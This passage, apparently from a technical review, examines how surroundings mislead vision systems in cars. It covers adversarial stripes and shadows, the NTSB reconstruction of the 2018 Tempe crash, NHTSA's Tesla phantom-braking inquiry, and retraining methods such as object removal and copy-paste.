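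In a full-size test on a closed site, a car running Openpilot followed the stripes out of its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The test used one car at one site, and the real markings were only 1.6 metres apart, about half the width of an ordinary lane. The narrow lane may have made the program more likely to follow the stripes.

People watching simulated drives rarely noticed the stripes. On a clear day, they reported them in about 20 percent of trials, but they also reported something unusual in about 14 percent of trials with similar videos that had no stripes. This small difference is a reason not to count on a supervising driver to spot the stripes.

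The most effective defence compared each frame with a Kalman filter's prediction of where the lane should be, based on its position in earlier frames. This prevented 58.5 to 68.0 percent of the false lanes. Compressing the image so heavily that it visibly deteriorated removed 39 to 45 percent, while blurring it or adding noise removed almost none. The tests covered systems that rely on a camera, and a car with a detailed map of the road would depend less on the markings its camera detects.

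### Staged and natural shadows

As with the crafted patterns, the success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often ordinary shadows cause errors. If a fraction *p* of possible shadows would mislead a network, and a program tries *N* of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 2 percent of shadows would mislead the network, a program that tries 150 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A shadow that falls on the sign by chance has only a 2 percent chance of causing an error.

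The search by Zhong and colleagues provides weak evidence that most shadows don't mislead the networks. When it succeeded with shadows of average darkness, it had needed an average of 91 tries for US signs and 127 for German ones. If most shadows misled the networks, one or two tries would usually have been enough. But a few difficult signs could have raised the average, and the program didn't choose its shadows independently. Classifying each sign under many random shadows would directly measure how often shadows mislead the networks.

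Natural shadows also have different shapes. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, sorts them into six types, including building shadows, dappled tree shade, and the thin shadows of poles, fences and wires. A single triangle with straight edges is simpler than most of these. Dappled shade has bright patches inside a dark area, as the lane experiment did, and the street segmentation model did worst in partial shade under trees. But sunlight through leaves rarely forms two long, parallel stripes, so this resemblance doesn't show that trees often create false lanes.

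Staged shadows need one strong light source, and both staged and natural shadows move with the sun. Zhong and colleagues simulated this movement for eight German speed limit signs, designing each shadow to mislead the network at 8:30 a.m. The errors lasted from less than a minute to several minutes. A natural shadow that caused the same error would probably also do so only briefly, so a test drive half an hour later could easily miss it.

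## What road investigations show

Crash investigators and safety regulators examine errors that happen on real roads, rather than in tests with pasted-in objects or designed shadows. One of the most detailed public records concerns a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed, to a tenth of a second, how the car had labelled her.

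A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman at 9:58 p.m. as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit street, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Nothing blocked the view. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label and location. For example, the system normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

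NTSB lists these labels and predictions for the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Lidar | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
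| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's lane |

The predictions kept returning to "stationary" because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It takes two positions to calculate a velocity:

velocity = (latest position − earlier position) / time between them

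After each change of label, the system had only the woman's latest position. The lane widths suggest that she walked about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds, or 5.4 feet per second. If the system had kept her positions from 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, it could have calculated that speed and predicted that 4.2 seconds later she would be about 23 feet further across the street, in the car's lane.

Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, the prediction was wrong. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had treated the woman as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second, and she had moved about half a foot in that time. With so little history, the system probably based its prediction on the goal it assigned to any bicycle in a traffic lane, which was to travel along the lane.

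The system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, so the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. To stop in time, it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the system wrongly predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard for a collision it could no longer prevent. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

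### A rule about crosswalks

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross the street only from their observed speed, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so the missing goal and the unstable labels made each other's effects worse.

This rule is an expectation about a place, but engineers specified which goals went with which labels and locations, whereas segmentation networks learn their correlations. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes the system as assigning goals after classifying an object. The rule could therefore cause the system to mispredict where a pedestrian would go even when it had labeled the pedestrian correctly.

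The engineers had reason to expect pedestrians at the crash site. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met people crossing between intersections. The median beside the site also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

In one sentence of the final report, NTSB says the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk was also why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. If so, the setting caused the wrong label as well as the wrong predicted path. But the report doesn't explain how the missing crosswalk could have changed the label. Elsewhere, NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it attributes the wrong label to the difficulty of identifying objects. There is strong evidence that location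 affected the predicted path, but only weak evidence that it affected the label.

The lane may still have affected the label, because a model trained on similar streets could learn that an object in a traffic lane is almost always a vehicle. After the crash, the city counted about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day on the street. A one-day count found 66 pedestrians, and an event nearby had probably raised that number. However, the published record doesn't include the training data or a test for this effect.

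The bicycle may also have caused wrong labels. If the object to be labelled is the woman, the bicycle is context, and Hoyer and colleagues found that bicycles often supported the label "rider" for people on Cityscapes streets. If the system instead grouped the woman and the bicycle into one object, the bicycle was part of that object and "bicycle" was a partly reasonable label. Neither explanation accounts well for the label "vehicle".

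Distance may explain some of the early errors. She was about 100 metres away when the lidar first detected her, and the report gives the lidar's range as "over 100 meters". Few laser points may have reached her at that distance. Distance is a weaker explanation for the later labels, because the car was only about 50 metres away when the system first labelled her a bicycle.

Errors in the camera images probably didn't cause most of these labels. The table lists radar or lidar as the source of each one, and the woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The camera may still have contributed, because the system combined data from all three sensors. Models that classify lidar points can also learn shortcuts, so context could have affected the labels even without a camera error.

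Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In response to an NTSB request for information, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to Uber, the newer version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay doesn't show how much those two changes helped, because the newer version also contained other changes and labelled her correctly.

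### Tesla cars that brake for nothing

Uber's concern about false alarms is relevant to a larger investigation into Tesla cars. Drivers reported that their cars had slowed suddenly on open roads, which they call phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

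NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla cars on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from the company. By then the inquiry covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Tesla had records of 25,731 incidents, which brought the total to 25,900 after duplicates were removed, or about 37 for every 1,000 cars. In a typical complaint, a car on a highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The investigators identified no collisions and cited a low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. They also wrote that closing it does not rule out a safety defect.

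The closing summary mentions shadows only when describing drivers' complaints, many of which involved fast roads in sunny conditions with shadows on the surface. It doesn't list shadows as a cause or mention overpasses. The suspicion about overpasses comes from other sources. For example, Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints* claims that the braking is more frequent at underpasses and where there are shadows, which the car can mistake for the side of a truck. That site is written for Tesla owners, and its claim is not an official finding.

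The mistake is plausible, since some systems do treat shadows as physical features of the road. But complaints alone can't show that shadows make braking more likely. Suppose 70 percent of complaints mentioned shadows. If 70 percent of the miles driven were also on shaded roads, the braking would be equally common with and without shadows. If only 35 percent of the miles were on such roads, the rate per mile would be

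(0.70 / 0.35) / (0.30 / 0.65) = 4.3

times as high with shadows. The closing summary gives neither percentage. Even a higher rate could have another cause, such as glare, because strong shadows require strong sunlight.

The timing provides a little evidence that the cameras were involved. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change. A car without radar has one less way to check whether an apparent obstacle is real. However, the match doesn't show what the cameras detected, and other parts of the software may have changed at the same time.

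Complaint numbers are also a poor measure of how often the cars braked. They rose from 354 when the inquiry opened to 758 by 4 May, the date of a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla, although Tesla had released software updates in February and March to reduce the braking. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the updates failed, because drivers may have been reporting older incidents after hearing about the inquiry. The investigators noted that complaints coincided with publicity. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain the fall, but so may declining public attention.

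NHTSA did ask for evidence that could have been more informative. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), it asked Tesla to name the "target detected during event" for each incident and to supply any video. In an earlier request (2024), it also asked for images and data logs. If a car had detected a truck where the video showed only a shadow on an empty road, that would be good evidence of a hallucinated object.

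The July request also mentions 148 video clips that an earlier investigation had classed as false-positive slowdowns. These clips are better evidence that the cars slowed without good reason than drivers' complaints are. But the specific questions about them covered only speed, duration and deceleration, so the answers would help the regulator judge how dangerous the braking was but would not show what triggered it.

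In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the regulator to permanently withhold the marked parts of its response because they revealed how its software worked and what data its cars recorded. Much of the response may therefore stay secret, and investigators may know more about the detected targets than they have published.

### Official findings and missing tests

No official finding from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a car mislabelled an object because of its setting, but several recent inquiries concern related failures. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. The driving system allegedly failed to detect when poor visibility had impaired it and failed to warn the driver properly. This problem differs from misleading surroundings because poor visibility weakens the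 evidence of the object itself.

Another investigation concerned a Tesla feature that lets users move a parked car by phone. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the regulator had received reports of about 100 crashes but none of injuries or deaths, and closed the case because the incidents were mainly minor and at low speed. The published result is about severity and does not address whether the system mislabelled people between cars, though parking areas would be a natural place to look for that error.

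The NTSB also investigated two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which partly automated Fords hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. A stationary vehicle in a fast lane is in an unusual place, but that alone doesn't show that the surroundings misled the system. It may have detected the vehicle too late, or labelled it correctly and failed to brake.

A manufacturer's explanation can sound more specific than the evidence allows. After a Tesla hit a truck in Florida in 2016, the company said its system had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. That would be a problem of low contrast, which makes the trailer's edge harder to see. It doesn't show that the system had learned not to expect a trailer there.

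Investigators usually have good evidence about the car's movements and the scene. For a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla gave them a 26-page event data recorder report, the car's log, forward-camera video and images from other cameras, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Investigators can use such records to establish the car's speed, what was in front of it and when it reacted. If the log includes labels, as in Tempe, they can connect a wrong label to what the car did next. To find out which cue caused the label, they need to run the original model on altered versions of its input.

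Uber's replay shows that a company can rerun recorded sensor data after a crash. Using the original software, Uber could have deleted the laser points that came from the bicycle and checked whether the label changed to pedestrian. It could also have kept the woman and the bicycle but moved them from the traffic lane to a crosswalk in the system's map. If the label then changed while the distance and the laser points on her body stayed the same, that would be evidence that the location had contributed to the error.

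## Whether retraining removes the errors

Running a model on altered pictures can show which cue caused a wrong label, while retraining can show whether the model learned to use that cue from its training data. If researchers remove the correlation between a cue and a label from the training pictures, retrain the model and find fewer errors in unusual surroundings, the correlation probably contributed to those errors.

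A retrained model can also improve without becoming less dependent on surroundings. Suppose a detector misses 30 percent of people between parked cars and 10 percent of people on open sidewalks. After retraining on pictures that show people in more varied places, it misses 20 and 7 percent. The gap has narrowed from 20 to 13 points, but misses fell by about a third in both settings. The new pictures could simply have made the detector better at recognising people in general. A strict test would compare it with a detector retrained on the same number of edited pictures that keep people in their usual surroundings.

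### Training on pictures with objects removed

Shetty and colleagues used their object-removal program for training as well as testing. They added edited pictures to the training batches of UperNet, the segmentation model that had often relied on cars to label roads and sidewalks. They tried three ways of choosing which object to remove. The first gave every object in the picture the same chance of being removed. The second favoured small objects, so a lamp covering 1 percent of the picture was 20 times as likely to be removed as a bed covering 20 percent. The third favoured objects from classes that the model already labelled well, which left the harder classes in the picture.

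They also tried two ways of treating the filled gap. Training either ignored those pixels or penalised the model for giving them the removed object's label. Without any edited pictures, UperNet's mIoU was 37.7 percent. With them, it was:

| Objects removed | Gap ignored | Gap penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with equal chance | 32.0 | Not reported |
| Mostly small ones | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Mostly easy classes | 37.5 | 38.5 |

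Removing objects with equal probability lowered the score by 5.7 points. Shetty and colleagues attribute the drop to large objects such as beds and sofas, which leave holes that the inpainting network fills badly. Retraining to fix one kind of error can therefore cause others if the images are poorly edited.

The best version was much less sensitive to missing objects. Removing an object affected segmentation of the road in at most 9 percent of images, down from 21 percent, and of the sidewalk in at most 14 percent, down from 22. But the same removal method produced both the training and test edits. A model trained on many inpainted patches may learn to ignore their blur and seams, which would lower these figures even if the model relied on cars as much as before.

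Unedited photographs avoid this problem. These are the IoU values, in percent, for streets with and without cars:

| | Standard training | Training with removed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Road, with cars | 86 | 86 |
| Road, without cars | 68 | 72 |
| Sidewalk, with cars | 67 | 65 |
| Sidewalk, without cars | 40 | 46 |

The scores rose only on streets without cars. A general improvement should have raised them on both kinds of street, so this is good evidence that the link between cars and these surfaces had caused some of the errors. It probably didn't cause all of them, because the gap between streets with and without cars is still 14 points for road and 19 for sidewalk. The sidewalk gap narrowed by 8 points, but 2 of those came from worse results on streets with cars.

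The experiment with only three classes (car, road and sidewalk) is harder to interpret. When Shetty and colleagues trained UperNet only on photographs with at least two of the classes, it scored 0.520 on photographs with a single class. Adding edited pictures to the training set raised this to 0.646, close to the 0.670 it reached when trained on all the photographs. But its score on photographs with two or more classes rose even more, from 0.713 to 0.86, so the improvement wasn't specific to objects that appeared without the other classes.

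With edited pictures added to the full set of about 5,000 photographs, the score on single-class photographs hardly changed (0.670 to 0.675), and the score on the whole test set fell from 0.774 to 0.742. Oddly, the model trained the same way on the smaller set did much better, scoring 0.82 on the whole test set. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this, and repeating each run several times would show how large they are.

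### Penalising the wrong order

For the classifier that often found a computer mouse without looking at it, Shetty and colleagues also built the removal test into the training loss. For each class in a picture, the loss includes the penalty

max(0, score with the object removed − lowest score with the object present)

In the earlier example, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. If 1.99 was the lowest score with the keyboard present, the penalty is the difference, 2.68. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the keyboard score for the image without monitors or lowering the keyboard score for the image without the keyboard.

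The penalty reduced violations of this order from 34 to 25 percent across all classes, and from 95 to less than 36 percent for the mouse class. Adding edited pictures without the penalty reduced the overall rate only to 32 percent. But edited pictures alone did better on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual situations. They raised mean average precision from 0.50 to 0.54, while the penalty raised it to 0.52. The violation test measures almost exactly what the penalty trains, so a large gain on it doesn't guarantee an equally large gain on real scenes.

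### Pasting in unlikely companions

Instead of removing an object's usual companions, Gairola and colleagues added unusual ones. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), takes the largest object in a training picture as the main object and pastes in others at random positions. It chooses the class of each pasted object with a probability proportional to

e^(3.5*A*), where *A* = (1 − NPMI)/2

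and it sets *A* to 1 for pairs of classes that never appear together in the COCO training photographs.

In the earlier invented collection, the NPMI was 0.61 for toaster and microwave and −0.25 for toaster and car. These pairs have *A* values of 0.195 and 0.625, which give weights of 2.0 and 8.9. In a picture of a toaster, the program is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to paste a car as a microwave. A giraffe, which never appears with a toaster in COCO, has a weight of 33 and is about 17 times as likely to be pasted as a microwave.

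AAS builds on two existing pasting methods. Simple Copy-Paste takes objects from another training photograph, while XPaste uses real cut-outs and ones made by an image generator. Gairola and colleagues trained a model with one of these methods. They then went back to a late stage of training, added 7,805 generated scenes with unlikely combinations, and repeated the remaining steps with AAS. The final model averages the weights of the two versions.

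These are the F1 scores of the classifier DINOv3 after training the whole network. The photographs come from COCO, and the synthetic scenes are the ones in STRANGE-Bench:

| Training | Photographs, typical | Photographs, unusual | Gap | Synthetic, typical | Synthetic, unusual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
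| XPaste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| XPaste with AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

XPaste alone narrowed the gap by 1.4 points on photographs and 22.9 on synthetic scenes. Adding AAS raised those figures to 1.6 and 23.0, so favoring unlikely companions added very little. Even that small gain could come from the extra scenes or from averaging the weights. It may also be chance, because scores varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.5 points for the models trained with AAS.

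Co-occurrence may still have mattered. Gairola and colleagues write that ordinary pasting preserves the natural links between classes, but choosing pasted objects without regard to the picture should weaken those links. If each of 80 classes is equally likely to be pasted, a picture of a toaster is as likely to receive a giraffe as a microwave. XPaste may have worked so well because it already removed most of the correlation between classes.

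The artificial look of generated objects doesn't by itself explain why pasting helped. Another method, InstanceAug, also uses an image generator, but Gairola and colleagues class it as a method that doesn't introduce new objects. With InstanceAug, the gap on synthetic scenes stayed at 21.8 points.

Pasting makes pictures more crowded and shows objects at more sizes and positions, which might help by itself. The clearest control would reverse the sign in the AAS formula, so that the program pasted a microwave beside the toaster 4.5 times as often as it pasted a car there. If pasting objects that usually appear together narrowed the gap as much as pasting unlikely ones, the added variety would explain the improvement better than the broken correlation.

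### Why the gains were larger on synthetic scenes

The synthetic scenes left more room for improvement, because the gap under standard training was 22.2 points there and 5.5 points on photographs. But this explains only part of the difference, since XPaste with AAS eliminated the whole gap on synthetic scenes and only 29 percent of it on photographs.

The synthetic scenes also isolate the problem that pasting addresses, which is a model's reliance on familiar companions. They contain up to four unusual companions in the main comparison, and between 43 and 58 percent of the unusual pairs never appear in the COCO training photographs. A COCO photograph needs only one unusual companion, which must appear with the main object at least once in training. The synthetic objects are also meant to be fully visible, so a model that stops relying on familiar companions has a clear object to recognise.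 In a photograph, the object may also be small, blurred or partly hidden, and changing which objects appear together doesn't fix that.

Some of XPaste's gain may also come from its image generator. Its generated cut-outs came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the test scenes came from a larger model in the same family, so training with XPaste could have taught the classifier to recognise generated objects in general. Two results suggest that this effect was small. Simple Copy-Paste used only real objects and still narrowed the gap to 4.3 points. With XPaste, scores rose by 26.9 points on unusual synthetic scenes but only 4.1 on typical ones, although the same model generated both.

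AAS may have had another advantage, because its extra training scenes came from the same program as the benchmark. To check this, Gairola and colleagues tested the models on 3,234 benchmark scenes containing only classes absent from the extra scenes. XPaste with AAS still scored highest on unusual combinations for all three models in the study, so its lead didn't depend on having seen those classes in generated scenes.

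Training that eliminated the gap on synthetic scenes hardly changed it on the Objects365 photographs. When the researchers calculated NPMI from Objects365 itself, DINOv3's gap was 7.9 points with standard training, 7.8 with XPaste and 7.7 with AAS added. Most of this gap may come from other differences between the two groups of photographs, such as the size of the objects. Alternatively, the model may still rely on which objects usually appear together in real scenes, because pasted pictures are too different from real scenes to reduce that reliance. Comparing photographs in which the objects have the same size and visibility would help decide between these explanations.

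XPaste with AAS also narrowed the gap for the detector Co-DINO much more on synthetic scenes (from 6.3 to 1.0 points) than on COCO photographs (from 9.2 to 8.8 points).

### Removing companions or varying them

Gairola and colleagues also tried removing companions. They took the 35,858 COCO training photographs that contain exactly two classes, kept one class and inpainted the other. The table compares a DINOv3 classifier trained this way with one that had standard training for the same number of steps:

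| | Standard training | Companions removed |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on all COCO validation photographs | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| Gap on photographs | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Gap on synthetic scenes | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| F1 on pairs never seen together | 67.2 | 65.8 |

Removing objects from the training images hardly helped. Gairola and colleagues explain that removal only shows the model more objects by themselves, so a toaster beside a giraffe is still unlike anything in its training data. Pasting objects into the images trains the model on many different combinations of objects.

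This result seems to conflict with the gains that Shetty and colleagues got from removal, perhaps because the two groups mostly tested different errors. Training on pictures without cars prepares a model for streets where that familiar cue is missing. A toaster beside a giraffe lacks its usual cues and also has a misleading one. The classifier's gain on UnRel fits this explanation less well, because removal helped there even though the photographs show unusual situations. How the groups used the edited pictures may also matter. Shetty and colleagues added them to the originals, while partner removal seems to have replaced the originals, which would have left the model with fewer normal examples.

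In the case of the person between parked cars, erasing the cars beside people in the training pictures might help a model recognise people who stand alone, but it would also remove the few examples of people between cars. Pasting more people between cars directly addresses the shortage of such examples.

### The cost in ordinary scenes

Retraining can narrow the gap between a detector's results on typical and unusual photographs while making both worse. Mosaic, a method that combines four training pictures into one, narrowed Co-DINO's gap from 9.2 to 6.4 points, but only because average precision fell more on typical photographs, from 53.2 to 46.1, than on unusual ones, from 44.0 to 39.7.

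XPaste produced a real trade-off when Gairola and colleagues kept DINOv3's features fixed and trained only its last layer. F1 on typical photographs fell from 71.8 to 70.3, while F1 on unusual ones rose from 63.2 to 64.4. If a share *q* of the pictures in use is unusual, and we treat F1 as a simple average, the net change is

1.2*q* − 1.5(1 − *q*)

Retraining raises the average F1 score only if more than 56 percent of pictures are unusual. If 10 percent are unusual, losses on typical pictures lower the average by 1.35 points, and gains on unusual ones raise it by 0.12. Retraining would then be worthwhile only if accuracy in an unusual scene mattered about 11 times as much as in a typical one. That could be true for a car that must not miss a pedestrian, though these F1 scores cover 80 kinds of object and count missed objects and false alarms equally.

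When Gairola and colleagues trained the whole network, the trade-off disappeared. XPaste raised F1 by 0.4 points on typical photographs and 1.8 on unusual ones. When only the last layer was trained, the fixed features probably didn't separate some objects well enough from the things that usually appear with them, so the layer could reduce its use of context only by losing useful evidence. Training the whole network lets the features change too.

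The results with XPaste's synthetic scenes fit this explanation. Training only the last layer on these scenes narrowed the gap from 23.9 to 8.1 points, and training the whole network eliminated it. Much of the reliance on nearby objects therefore came from how the last layer combined the features, but some seems to have been in the features themselves. Achara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about segmentation, finding that models trained on biased backgrounds had learned less about the birds.

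Pasting can still lower a detector's scores. In the patch experiments by Saha and colleagues, training YOLOv2 on pictures with out-of-place objects lowered its score on ordinary pictures by 11 points. XPaste also lowered Co-DINO's average precision by 1.2 points on typical COCO photographs and by 1.0 on unusual ones. Simple Copy-Paste with AAS raised the same scores by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The loss seems to depend on the network, the quality of the cut-outs and the rest of the training, so a gain for one model is weak evidence that the same method will suit another.

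### Training with new backgrounds

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether a detector would depend less on its surroundings after training on objects in new places. They trained YOLO26M on about 118,000 COCO photographs, then trained other copies with about 11,000 edited pictures added. Each copy got one kind of edit. Some edits moved objects onto other photographs or plain patterns, while others shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved an object within its original scene. The researchers tested all the copies on 990 photographs that they had kept out of training. The table shows five of the nine detectors:

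| Edited pictures added | Score on ordinary photographs | Average precision kept on new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 34.6% |
| Objects on other photographs | 89.9 | 38.5% |
| Objects on random patterns | 90.4 | 35.5% |
| Shrunken objects | 90.3 | 35.6% |
| Rotated objects | 89.9 | 34.8% |

The last column is the best evidence about backgrounds. Training with objects on other photographs raised the share of average precision that the detector kept by 3.9 points. The seven other kinds of edit raised it by only 0.8 points on average, so about 3 points seem to come from seeing objects on new natural backgrounds, rather than from having more varied pictures. This supports the claim that the link between objects and backgrounds causes some errors. But the detector still lost more than 60 percent of its average precision on new backgrounds. Either 11,000 pictures were too few to break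 the link, or much of the loss has other causes, such as the pasting. (In the main test of the same benchmark, YOLO26M kept 93 percent, so the two set-ups must differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare.)

The gains on ordinary photographs are weaker evidence about context. Shrinking objects in their original scenes helped slightly more than giving them new backgrounds, which suggests that varied pictures help for several reasons. Zlotnikov and colleagues argue that the nature of the edits must explain the gains, since repeating training pictures tends to make detectors worse. Even if they are right, the gains could come from changes in an object's size or position.

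The score that Zlotnikov and colleagues call average precision is also unusual. In every row, the score and the number of missed objects per 100 photographs add up to 100. We would expect this if the score measured only how often the detector found one particular object in each photograph. The fall in misses and the rise in average precision would then be the same improvement reported twice.

Such a score might also hide false alarms. Training with new natural backgrounds increased the number of boxes the detector drew by 36 percent. The original detector found about 88 of the counted objects per 100 photographs, so it drew at least that many boxes, and the retrained detector added at least 32 more. But it found only about 2 more of the counted objects per 100 photographs. The other added boxes may correctly mark objects that were not counted, or they may be false alarms. Counting correct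 and incorrect boxes separately would show whether the detector had improved or only drew more boxes.

Retraining with new backgrounds helped little with other kinds of change, such as rotation. On the four tests without new backgrounds, the average rose from 87.2 percent for the original detector to 88.0 percent for the retrained one. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a much larger average gain of 11.3 points because their average for the original detector includes the test with new backgrounds, which was by far the hardest, while their average for the retrained detector leaves it out.

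### Keeping context separate

Edited training pictures make surroundings a less reliable cue, so a model may use them less even where they would help. Another approach changes the network so that it can use object and context separately. Gairola and colleagues cite an early example, *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), which divides a network's features between the two.

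CRTNet, from the earlier comparison with people, combines an object-only prediction, weighted by *p*, with one that includes the scene, weighted by 1 − *p*. Suppose the object-only prediction gives "person" a probability of 0.9, and the prediction with context gives it 0.2 because of the surrounding cars. If *p* is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76, and the model still labels the person correctly. If *p* is 0.3, the probability falls to 0.41, and the model may choose "car" instead.

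This design kept the benefit of context but gave too little protection against misleading surroundings. In the tests with large pasted objects, CRTNet's score fell by nearly six times as many points from suitable to unsuitable scenes as the score of DenseNet, whose input contained almost nothing except the object.

The training data may be the reason. If most training pictures show objects in suitable scenes, both predictions are usually right, and training does little to teach the network when *p* should be high. Training CRTNet on objects pasted into unsuitable scenes would test this. If *p* then rose only where the scene was misleading, the network should make fewer errors there and still benefit from context in suitable scenes. If it lost that benefit, it would have learned to ignore context in general.
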